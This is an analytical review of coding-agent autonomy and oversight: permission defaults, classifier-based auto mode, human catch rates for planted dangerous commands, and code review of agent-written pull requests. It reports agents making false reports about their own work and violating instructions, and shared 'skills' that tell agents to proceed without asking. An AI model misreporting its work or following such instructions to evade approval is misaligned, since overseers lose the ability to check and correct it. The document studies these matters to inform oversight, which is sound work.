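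After the change, a person who does nothing ends up in auto mode. Suppose 40% of users actively prefer to run without prompts, 10% actively prefer to approve each action, and the other 50% keep whatever they are given. If *a* is the share who choose to go without prompts and *m* the share who choose manual approval, then

$$\text{rate under the old default} = a = 40\%$$

$$\text{rate under the new default} = 1 - m = 90\%$$

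The measured rate more than doubles overnight, although nobody's opinion of the agent has changed. The 50-point jump is the share of people who never change the setting. Willison (2026), an independent developer, heard from Anthropic staff that almost everyone there uses auto mode, but this claim is also hard to interpret because auto mode is the default there too.

The two numbers also measure different things. In February, full auto-approve meant that no one reviewed individual actions. In auto mode, a classifier reviews them and can block them. A programmer who switched from full auto-approve to auto mode has given the agent less freedom, but a chart that combines the two settings would show no change.

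Active choices are more informative, and many users had made them before the default changed. In its August announcement, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. By June, almost half of active terminal users had written a rule allowing certain commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. So many people did want fewer prompts. Their reasons are less clear, since a person can get tired of clicking "approve" without coming to think the agent is reliable.

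Under the new default, the most useful figure would be the share of users who switch back to Manual mode, especially after something goes wrong. On some plans, Claude Code also shows a one-time prompt to change to auto mode to users who had earlier saved a different default. The share who accept would be better evidence of preferences than the overall rate, although people also click through prompts like that.

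OpenAI took a different approach with Codex. By default, Codex confines the agent to a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can edit files and run commands freely, and asks for approval before the agent acts outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) introduced an alternative in which a second agent judges those requests. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In May 2026 users still had to turn it on, because Codex sent approval requests to the human user by default, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026).

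The approval setting greatly affects how often people are interrupted. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval in either mode. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but only three did when the second agent reviewed them. Measuring autonomy by counting interruptions would therefore show a more than two-hundredfold increase, even with the same model doing the same work. Comparing vendors this way would also be misleading, because a Codex user on default settings sees no prompt for most of the actions that would have triggered one under the old Claude Code default.

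Permission settings don't undermine the evidence that Codex users ask for larger jobs, because users write their own prompts. The settings could still encourage larger requests indirectly, by making it practical to leave a long job running.

### What vendors gain from longer runs

Anthropic and OpenAI earn more when customers use more computing, and more autonomous work tends to use more of it. Across output types in the Anthropic index, average autonomy correlated at 0.68 with the typical amount of text processed in chat and Cowork. Both companies also market agents that users don't have to watch. Trębacz and colleagues write that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes to ask about a routine web request. In its August announcement, Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave models running for hours.

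More use doesn't always earn the vendor more money, though. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so an extra hour of agent work costs the vendor money unless it leads them to upgrade. Anthropic changed the default for subscribers first, and stopped charging them for the text the classifier processes. These changes look more like an attempt to make the product attractive than an attempt to increase usage charges.

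Neither company seems likely to invent its usage counts, but commercial interest probably affects what they publish and how they interpret it. A deployment overhang is a convenient finding for a company that sells agents, because it implies that customers should use them more. The claim that auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests is also convenient, and teams that adopted the option early may have been faster already. But Anthropic also published the fall in its longest turns after mid-January, and it warns in footnotes that default settings may have shaped its results.

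Independent checks would help most with the claims vendors use to justify new default settings. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. Cursor and Jellyfish also have products to sell, so agreement among these vendors isn't independent evidence.

### How to tell the causes apart

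A vendor could settle much of this by randomising the default. Half of new accounts would start in Manual mode and half in auto mode, and everyone could still switch. Any later difference between the groups in turn length or request size would be due to the setting. The share of each group that switched would show how many users have real preferences and how many keep whichever mode they are given.

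Anthropic's rollout came fairly close to such an experiment by accident. From August 14 until version 2.1.283 arrived, the default had changed on some plans but not on others. Let *A* be the average turn length on the plans that switched and *B* the average on those that didn't, before (0) and after (1) August 14. Then

$$\text{effect of the default} = (A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0)$$

If turns lengthened by 20 seconds on plans where the default changed and by 5 seconds on the others, the new default accounts for 15 seconds, and the other 5 come from something that affected everyone, such as a new model. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that turn length would have changed by the same amount in both groups if the default had stayed the same. That is debatable here because large companies and individual subscribers use agents for different work and may adopt models at different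 speeds.

Researchers have already used the method on coding agents. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, estimates how adopting Cursor affected the speed and quality of software projects. Sarkar studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default way of working. LeadDev reports that the 24 organisations that used the agent by default merged 39% more pull requests than expected from a comparison with eight similar organisations that didn't. The comparison group is small, and merged pull requests measure output, not trust. But the study shows that researchers can treat a change of default as an experiment.

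Separating trust from capability would require a study that follows the same people across several model releases while their permission settings stay fixed. If the longest turns grow mainly in the weeks after each release, and only among users who switch models, better models are the likely cause. If they keep growing among people who stay with an old model, experience or a better product is more likely the cause. Vendors have the records to check this, and the months before August 2026 are the best period to study because everyone had the same default then.

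## Do users give agents more freedom where agents are more reliable?

If growing trust explains part of the rise in unattended coding, that trust may or may not be justified. Researchers studied the same problem with autopilots and factory controls long before coding agents existed. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of that research, defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by relying on it.

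Calibrated trust avoids two errors, which Lee and See call overtrust (trusting a system more than its abilities justify) and distrust (trusting it less than they justify). When the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

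A person can trust an agent about the right amount on average, but too little on some tasks and too much on others. Suppose an agent gets 90% of small bug fixes right but only 30% of database migrations, and a programmer leaves it unattended for 60% of each. The programmer is watching too many bug fixes and too few migrations. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks functional specificity because it doesn't vary with the agent's reliability at each task. Trust has temporal specificity if it rises and falls as the system's ability changes over time.

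If users give coding agents more freedom where the agents are more reliable, three predictions follow. Users should allow more freedom on the kinds of task where agents succeed more often. The users who loosen control should be those who get better results. And users should loosen control as agents improve and tighten it after agents fail.

Usage data alone aren't enough for these tests, because they record what people do, and trust is an attitude. Lee and See point out that time pressure or effort can change how much people rely on a system while their trust stays the same. How much freedom an agent should have also depends on the harm a mistake could do. It may be reasonable to let an agent that is right 95% of the time work freely on a test file but not on customer records.

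### Can developers tell how well AI is working?

Users can match their trust to an agent's reliability only if they notice how well it is doing. METR's 2025 trial gave reason to doubt that they do. Sixteen experienced open-source developers brought 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, but according to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a commentary on the trials, they thought it sped them up by about 20%.

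The slowdown finding is now dated. According to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), the first trial's data ended in June 2025, and a second experiment began that August with more developers and newer tools. METR estimated from the second experiment that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals range from a sizeable speed-up to a 9% slowdown.

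The true gain was probably larger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. Many developers also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. METR concludes that newer models probably speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

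The gap between perceived and actual gains is harder to dismiss. Participants in a May 2026 survey reported a median threefold speed-up and a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any subgroup, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier trial in mind. The staff may have overcorrected, but it is more likely that the other participants' estimates are too high.

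Developers may be able to tell which tasks suit AI even if they misjudge how much it helps. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the second experiment's data. AI saved an estimated 12% of the time on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample. Developers made these predictions before learning whether they could use AI, so they couldn't have adjusted them to fit the result. The difference is small and the data are noisy, so this is only weak evidence of good judgement. The estimates also measure speed rather than reliability, and a developer who misjudges the time saved may still be right that the code works.

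### Across tasks

People seem at first to supervise agents least where agents fail most. In its February study, Anthropic also examined individual actions that agents took through its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. A human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. In METR's tests, agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so users who matched their supervision to agents' reliability would presumably be more involved in the complex tasks.

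Anthropic offers two explanations for why users give agents more independence on complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who allow more independence. The first explains why users stop approving each step, but it doesn't show that the agent is reliable enough to work without approval.

The way Anthropic counted could also produce the gap. Suppose people supervise 87 of every 100 jobs, simple or complex, but on complex work an unsupervised job involves 3.3 times as many actions as a supervised one. The share of actions with a human involved is then

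$$\frac{87}{87 + 13 \times 3.3} \approx 0.67$$

People would supervise as many complex jobs as simple ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents deployments with long chains of actions. Claude judged whether humans were involved and sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper limits.

Some of the complex work may also carry little risk. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest-looking actions were security tests, and it rated only 0.8% of all actions as irreversible. On its ten-point scales, agents retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while agents running routine checks on computer systems scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. It is sensible for agents to have more autonomy where the risk is lower, but the score of 7.7 for autonomy in cryptocurrency trading is less reassuring. Anthropic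 chose these examples for their extreme scores, so they don't establish a general pattern.

Claude Code users interrupt more often on complex tasks. Claude's requests for clarification increase even faster with complexity, and are more than twice as frequent on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This could mean that Claude hands back control where it is least reliable, but it stops for a mix of reasons. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access, which has little to do with how well it can do the job.

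Independent data make the agent's clarifying questions look less useful as a safeguard. Anthropic had found that Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. In the latest version of *SWE-chat*, which covers almost 18,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5%. *SWE-chat* calls the difference from Anthropic's result surprising, and nobody has explained it. The developers in the dataset opted into public logging and may be unusual, but how often the agent asks varies too much between datasets for its questions to be a good basis for trust.

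The same data allow a more direct comparison, because they include how much of the final code the agent wrote. The researchers call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of that code. They also scanned the code before and after each change with Semgrep, a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Share of the agent's code that users kept | New security flaws per 1,000 added lines |
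| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human only | 25.0% | Not applicable | 0.12 |
| Human and agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent only (vibe coding) | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Users kept the largest share of agent code in the sessions where flaws were most common. This looks like overtrust, but the way sessions are sorted could also contribute. A programmer who rewrites even 2% of the agent's lines moves the session from the bottom row to the middle one. The middle row therefore includes the sessions in which someone found something to fix, which alone would lower the share of code kept there. The projects may also differ between rows, and a security flaw matters less in a weekend game than in a payment system.

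People who let the agent write all the code objected to its work after roughly 46% of their prompts, about the same rate as everyone else. They evidently noticed many cases where it hadn't done what they asked, but security flaws are easy to miss when the program appears to work.

People explain what they delegate mostly by how easily they can check it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents tended to delegate work that was easy to verify, self-contained or unimportant, and to keep high-level design for themselves. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. But they also delegated work that bored them, and some used Claude in areas they knew little about, where mistakes are harder to spot. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw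 that someone less experienced could have missed. The survey wasn't anonymous, so staff may have described better habits than they had.

Users give agents more freedom on some tasks than on others. This freedom seems to vary with how easily people can check the result and how serious a mistake would be. There is little evidence that it varies with how often the agent succeeds, and the security figures suggest that it doesn't.

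### Across users

Claude Code users with about 750 sessions turn on full auto-approve roughly twice as often as newcomers. But interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Newcomers seldom need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance.

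Older research on automation suggests that people can trust a machine and still watch it closely. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a measure of complacency about automation caught 53% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 19%.

But the rise in interruptions needn't mean closer watching. A longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt. Suppose everyone has the same chance of interrupting in any given minute, and experienced users' turns last *k* times as long as newcomers'. The whole rise from 5% to 9% then follows if

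$$1 - 0.95^{k} = 0.09, \quad \text{so } k \approx 1.8$$

Turns that ran 80% longer would be enough. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Interruptions also don't always catch mistakes. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

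The rise in auto-approval could come from which users stay, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20% of new users always auto-approve and the other 80% never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of those who get there. People who distrust an agent have a reason to stop using it, and people who don't wait at prompts can fit in more sessions. The 750-session users are also unusual. Anthropic's chart covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February must have averaged about five a day.

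Anthropic's June study gives better evidence that freedom goes to the right people. A classifier rated how well each user understood the task. It counted a session as a verified success if it judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or a committed change. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or above did so in 28% to 33%. This comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

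Experts also get about 140% more actions from each prompt than novices do. Most of this gap seems to reflect differences in the work and the users. After controlling for such differences, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up its five-level scale. Four steps make

$$1.09^{4} \approx 1.41$$

or 41% more actions for an expert than for a novice, well short of the raw difference. Success also rises only slightly beyond the intermediate level, while the number of actions keeps growing.

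The success figures are partly circular. Users' expertise is judged partly by what they ask Claude to verify, and users who ask for tests are more likely to end up with the passing tests that count as hard evidence of success. Some of the more expert users' advantage may therefore come from having proof of success. There is still a gap on the looser measure, with 77% of novice sessions at least partly successful, compared with 91% to 92% for intermediate users and above.

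People new to agents may trust them too little at first. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues gave 20 students 40 minutes each with GitHub Copilot, which then mostly suggested code, and with OpenHands, a coding agent. All of the students used Copilot regularly, and none had used an agent. They solved 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, and correct solutions took 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent, about half as much as with Copilot. Yet 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, and the students tended to prefer Copilot for future work.

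This may be distrust in Lee and See's sense, or a reasonable preference for a tool whose work users can follow. The study is small, it used models from spring 2025, and some of the researchers worked for the company behind OpenHands. But if beginners generally start too wary, part of the later move to auto-approve brings their trust closer to what the agents' reliability warrants.

On the whole, users who get more work from each prompt also get better results, so users seem to give agents more freedom roughly where agents are more reliable. But the data don't link results to permission settings. Anthropic broke down auto-approval by users' length of experience and success by their understanding of the task, and someone with 750 sessions can still be a novice at a particular task. Comparing results between users who auto-approve and similar users who don't would be a much better test.

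### Over time

Anthropic's staff provide the clearest case of freedom and success rising together. In late 2025, as Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, interventions per session fell by 39%. People intervene in response to failures, so whether that drop was proportionate depends on the starting success rate. If success rose from 28% to 56%, failures fell from 72% to 44%, which is also a drop of 39%. If it rose from 10% to 20%, failures fell by only 11%, and staff cut back their interventions much faster than the agent improved.

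Even a perfect match between the success rate and the intervention figure would be rough evidence. Claude judged the successes itself, and the success rate covers only the hardest of four categories of task, while the intervention figure appears to average over all sessions.

Anthropic compared internal transcripts from February and August 2025 and found that the longest chain of actions without human input had grown from 9.8 to 21.2 on average. Human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, although the tasks had become somewhat harder. In interviews, staff described building up trust step by step. One compared it to using Google Maps first for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Calibrated trust would develop this way, but so could overtrust if each step felt like a success.

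Outside the company, complaints about agents have become less frequent. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for breakdowns that a developer had objected to, and found 16,118. The rate of these breakdowns fell steadily between February 2025 and April 2026, by a total of about 12 per 100 user messages on their fitted trend.

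Over an overlapping period, developers let agents write more of their code. The share of vibe-coding sessions in *SWE-chat* rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, while the rate of interruptions stayed stable. This fits calibrated trust, which would lead users to delegate more as agents cause fewer breakdowns. The two studies aren't fully independent, since more than a quarter of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' study came from *SWE-chat*.

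Complaints may also have fallen because developers paid less attention, since Tang and colleagues could count only failures that someone noticed and mentioned. A shift toward command-line agents late in the period probably contributed as well. Developers objected to 5.1 breakdowns per 100 messages when they used agents from the command line, compared with 13.2 when they used them inside a code editor. But when command-line agents caused damage, it was more likely to spread beyond the code to the wider project or to outside systems.

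Faulty code also made up a shrinking share of breakdowns, while violations of explicit instructions and false reports about the agent's own work made up a growing share. Because breakdowns fell overall, false reports may not have become more common. But they make it especially hard for users to match an agent's freedom to its reliability. If an agent reports that an upload worked and the user doesn't check, the user will remember a failure as a success and may give the agent more freedom next time.

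Among the breakdowns with a visible fix, 91% needed the developer to push back, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. These figures exaggerate how much agents depend on people, because developers would seldom have objected to a mistake that the agent quietly repaired, so few such mistakes would have entered the data. Visible fixes were also rare, at 9% of all breakdowns. Still, much of the reliability that users experience seems to come from their own corrections, so someone who stops checking because the results have been good may get worse results.

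Calibrated users would also tighten control after a failure, and with good reason. Tang and colleagues found that a session with a breakdown was followed by another such session in the same project 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Difficult projects and demanding developers could explain some of this, but a bad session is still a useful warning about the next. The published figures don't show whether people respond by turning permission prompts back on or handing over smaller tasks. Over months, freedom and apparent reliability have risen together. Calibrated trust would produce that pattern, but so would a habit of loosening control a little more each time nothing seems to go wrong.

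## How much do human approvals and reviews still catch?

People whose checks never find anything will conclude that the agent is reliable, whether or not it is. Knowing a check's catch rate helps in judging whether users have good reason to supervise less. The catch rate is the share of serious mistakes that the check stops, out of those that would otherwise have gone through. Nominal oversight has a catch rate close to zero, however often someone clicks "approve".

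A check can fail even when the person notices the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the agent continues, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what happens next.

More often, people don't notice mistakes. Psychologists call this automation complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, it occurs when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and misses failures as a result. It affects experts as well as novices, and it is more likely when the system is highly reliable. Better coding agents could therefore make their supervisors worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

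Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review linked complacency to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output as correct. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* says they saw both as involving a lack of monitoring, with attention playing a central role. People probably can't fix this through willpower, since *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people couldn't effectively watch for rare events over many hours.

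Nominal oversight can also do harm by reassuring people. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people can't reliably prevent the harms these algorithms cause, so rules requiring human oversight create a false sense of security and let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the results. The same could happen if a company gave a coding agent access to a customer database because a person approves each command.

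### Approval rates are poor evidence

When Anthropic announced the new default in August 2026, it reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. It takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. But careful reviewers would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them were safe. For example, if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

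Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous prompts that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that they reject. Then

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - \big[\,d\,c + (1-d)\,f\,\big]$$

A reviewer who catches every dangerous command can have the same approval rate as one who catches none. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who catches all the dangerous ones and rejects 2.9% of the harmless ones approves 97% of commands, and so does a reviewer who catches none and rejects 3% of the harmless ones.

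Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is good evidence that they read the plans rather than approving them by reflex. Plans are only loosely comparable to prompts, though, because sensible people can disagree about the choices in a plan, and many users who see one asked for it because they wanted to review it. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure the share of mistakes they catch.

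Users' settings are more direct evidence of nominal oversight. Many of the rules users have written to reduce approval prompts let the agent run any Python or Node.js program without asking. Such a program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. These users may still be asked to approve an unfamiliar command, even though the agent could do the same thing in a program without approval.

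### A planted dangerous command

To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

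The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts imply this breakdown:

| | Tester approved the command | Tester stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode blocked it | 800 | 137 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 110 | 6 |

The bottom row suggests that people would add little as a backup to the classifier. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, testers stopped six, which would raise the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If human and machine mistakes were unrelated, testers should have stopped about 16 of them. The numbers are small, but people seem to have struggled with the same commands as the classifier.

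Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts, so the late-session testers did little better than someone rejecting prompts at random at that rate. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly may also have gotten through more prompts before the planted command appeared, in which case some of the decline reflects differences between testers.

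The testers weren't risking their own code, and a programmer guarding a live database would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands they had to catch were meant to be obvious. Anthropic was also defending a product change, and its announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Still, people working on their own code would need a catch rate more than six times as high as the testers' to match auto mode, so auto mode probably does catch more than they would, though the exact gap may differ.

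Anthropic's data from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions. If sessions were flagged even when auto mode blocked the dangerous attempt, the auto mode group would contain many harmless sessions, which would lower its percentage. Users also had to opt in to auto mode at the time, so the two groups may have done different work.

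Willison points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The testers let through about 86%, nearly eight times as many. If the share of dangerous commands stays the same, a user who switches to auto mode can run nearly eight times as many commands before the same number of dangerous ones get through. Someone who starts running several agents all day could run enough extra commands to offset much of that improvement.

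Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. OpenAI's documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* also recommends human approval for consequential actions, because automated monitoring can miss problems. The testers did badly, but a person who sees two prompts a day is in a better position to judge them than one who sees fifty in a session, especially if both prompts concern something important. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, and reads each review before it goes out.

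### Who reviews the finished change?

As approval prompts disappear, people mainly check an agent's work at the end of the job. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an important security boundary. When people approve only the finished work, a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has looked at it.

On GitHub, where developers store and share code, coding agents usually submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss and approve before someone merges it into the project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Of the pull requests that were reviewed, 59% had only AI reviewers, so only about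 16% of the total had a human reviewer.

This mostly reflects which projects use agents, rather than a collapse of oversight. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, people reviewed 30% of agent-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. Their comments differed more clearly, because much of what looked like review of agent-written changes was people telling an agent what to do next. About 26% of their comments on those changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

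Figures for merged changes vary even more. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written baseline of about 14% by early 2026. But Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found that 44% of 230 merged agent-written pull requests from May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. The share with human review ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor.

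Measures of how much review agents' code gets depend heavily on how a study treats the developer who gave the agent the job. Amplifying doesn't count a pull request's author as a reviewer, so if an agent works through a developer's account, that developer's own reading of the code isn't counted. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no check more independent than that. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

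A developer who reads an agent's code is seeing it for the first time, so they may catch slips that an author would overlook in their own work. But if the developer misunderstood what the customer wanted, they will probably approve code with the same misunderstanding, which a colleague might have caught.

Some projects are stricter about merging agents' changes than people's. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared about 2,000 pull requests in five repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the people's. Of the changes without such approval, projects merged 12% of the agents' and 61% of the people's. When a person's unapproved change was merged, the person who wrote it had usually merged it themselves. Almost all of the agents' changes came from Devin, a coding agent that submits work under its own account. An agent that uses a developer's account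 might also be able to merge changes with that developer's permissions.

### Do reviewers become more lenient?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, mostly in the first half of 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

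Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the increase in approvals and decrease in comments better than justified trust does, because reviewers with justified trust would keep inspecting the code as closely as before. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely people inspect code. People comment mainly when they object to something, so better code would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct measure of whether the code improved.

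They also try to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the passage of time, and find that experience matters and the date hardly does. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same result and adds that the size of the change doesn't explain it either. Both studies use the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent samples. Experience and date are also hard to separate, because each reviewer gained experience as time passed. Agents were improving quickly in 2025, so an apparent effect of experience could partly reflect better agents.

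Agarwal and colleagues measured a different quantity, the number of unreviewed merges, and found it falling, so both results could be right. Projects may have started requiring someone to look at each agent-written change while reviewers became less thorough. This shift from no oversight toward nominal oversight would look like an improvement on a chart of review rates.

### What an approval can hide

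*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) is an unusually detailed study of records from July to October 2026 at Manji's own company, a financial software startup in London. From October 3, all 263 changes that people or agents merged into the main codebase had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's.

For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change itself also carried signs of an agent's work. GitHub's records show one person writing and another approving, but both may have been agents. Manji says he made some of these decisions himself and left others to agents, and that nobody recorded which. An auditor therefore couldn't tell how many of the 71 approvals a person had decided on. By mid-October, 43 of those changes were in the live product.

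His two engineers also relied on agents. One said that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and the engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post. Both said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One of them ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated checks had passed. Reading the diff by itself, which is what most people mean by reviewing code, added little.

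Catching a problem didn't always prevent it. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. This is an example of Jarmak's advisory review, since the engineer noticed the problem but the outcome stayed the same.

People didn't read every line in the past, either. Vercel, a web hosting company, examined human reviews in its largest code repository before automating many of them. According to its *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, people had approved more than half of the pull requests without comment and had rubber-stamped 18% in under five minutes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent-written changes and found that 79% showed no back-and-forth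 with a reviewer and no edits by one. Silence doesn't always mean neglect, though, since some of these reviewers may have read good code and had nothing to add.

### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

Someone other than the user can also remove a check. Developers share "skills", packages of written instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) analysed 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub projects. About one in seventeen contained an instruction that loosened oversight, such as telling the agent to proceed without asking or to keep going until the work is done. An estimated 70% of these instructions applied unconditionally, while the rest applied only in certain situations, such as in a test environment.

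Instructions that tightened oversight were 2.7 times as common as those that loosened it, so the people who write skills aren't generally trying to escape supervision. But the loosening instructions were more common in riskier skills. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that run shell commands or install software had about 1.8 times the odds of containing one, and they didn't have more safeguards to compensate.

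These instructions spread mostly by copying. Among families of near-identical skills with a loosening instruction, 2.4% accounted for half of the copies. People who edited a copied skill left its instructions about oversight unchanged about 93% of the time. Many users may therefore have an agent that asks for approval less often because of a line they neither wrote nor read, and in usage data this would look like growing trust.

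The study doesn't show how often agents load these skills or obey them. An instruction can stop an agent from choosing to ask a question, but a permission prompt that the software enforces will still appear unless the agent finds a way around it. Sanko and Tian relied on an automated detector that found only about 61% of the loosening instructions in a test sample, and about 30% of its flags were wrong. The one-in-seventeen figure is therefore approximate, and more likely too low than too high.

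### Has human attention moved or disappeared?

Some people welcome the decline of line-by-line checking. The position paper *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human reviewers approve agents' code because it looks right and the tests pass, which provides no real assurance. It proposes that independent agents review the code and that people step in only when an agent is unsure or the change crosses a risk threshold. Anthropic's course page *AI in the PR review loop* describes human attention as moving "up a level", to whether a change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

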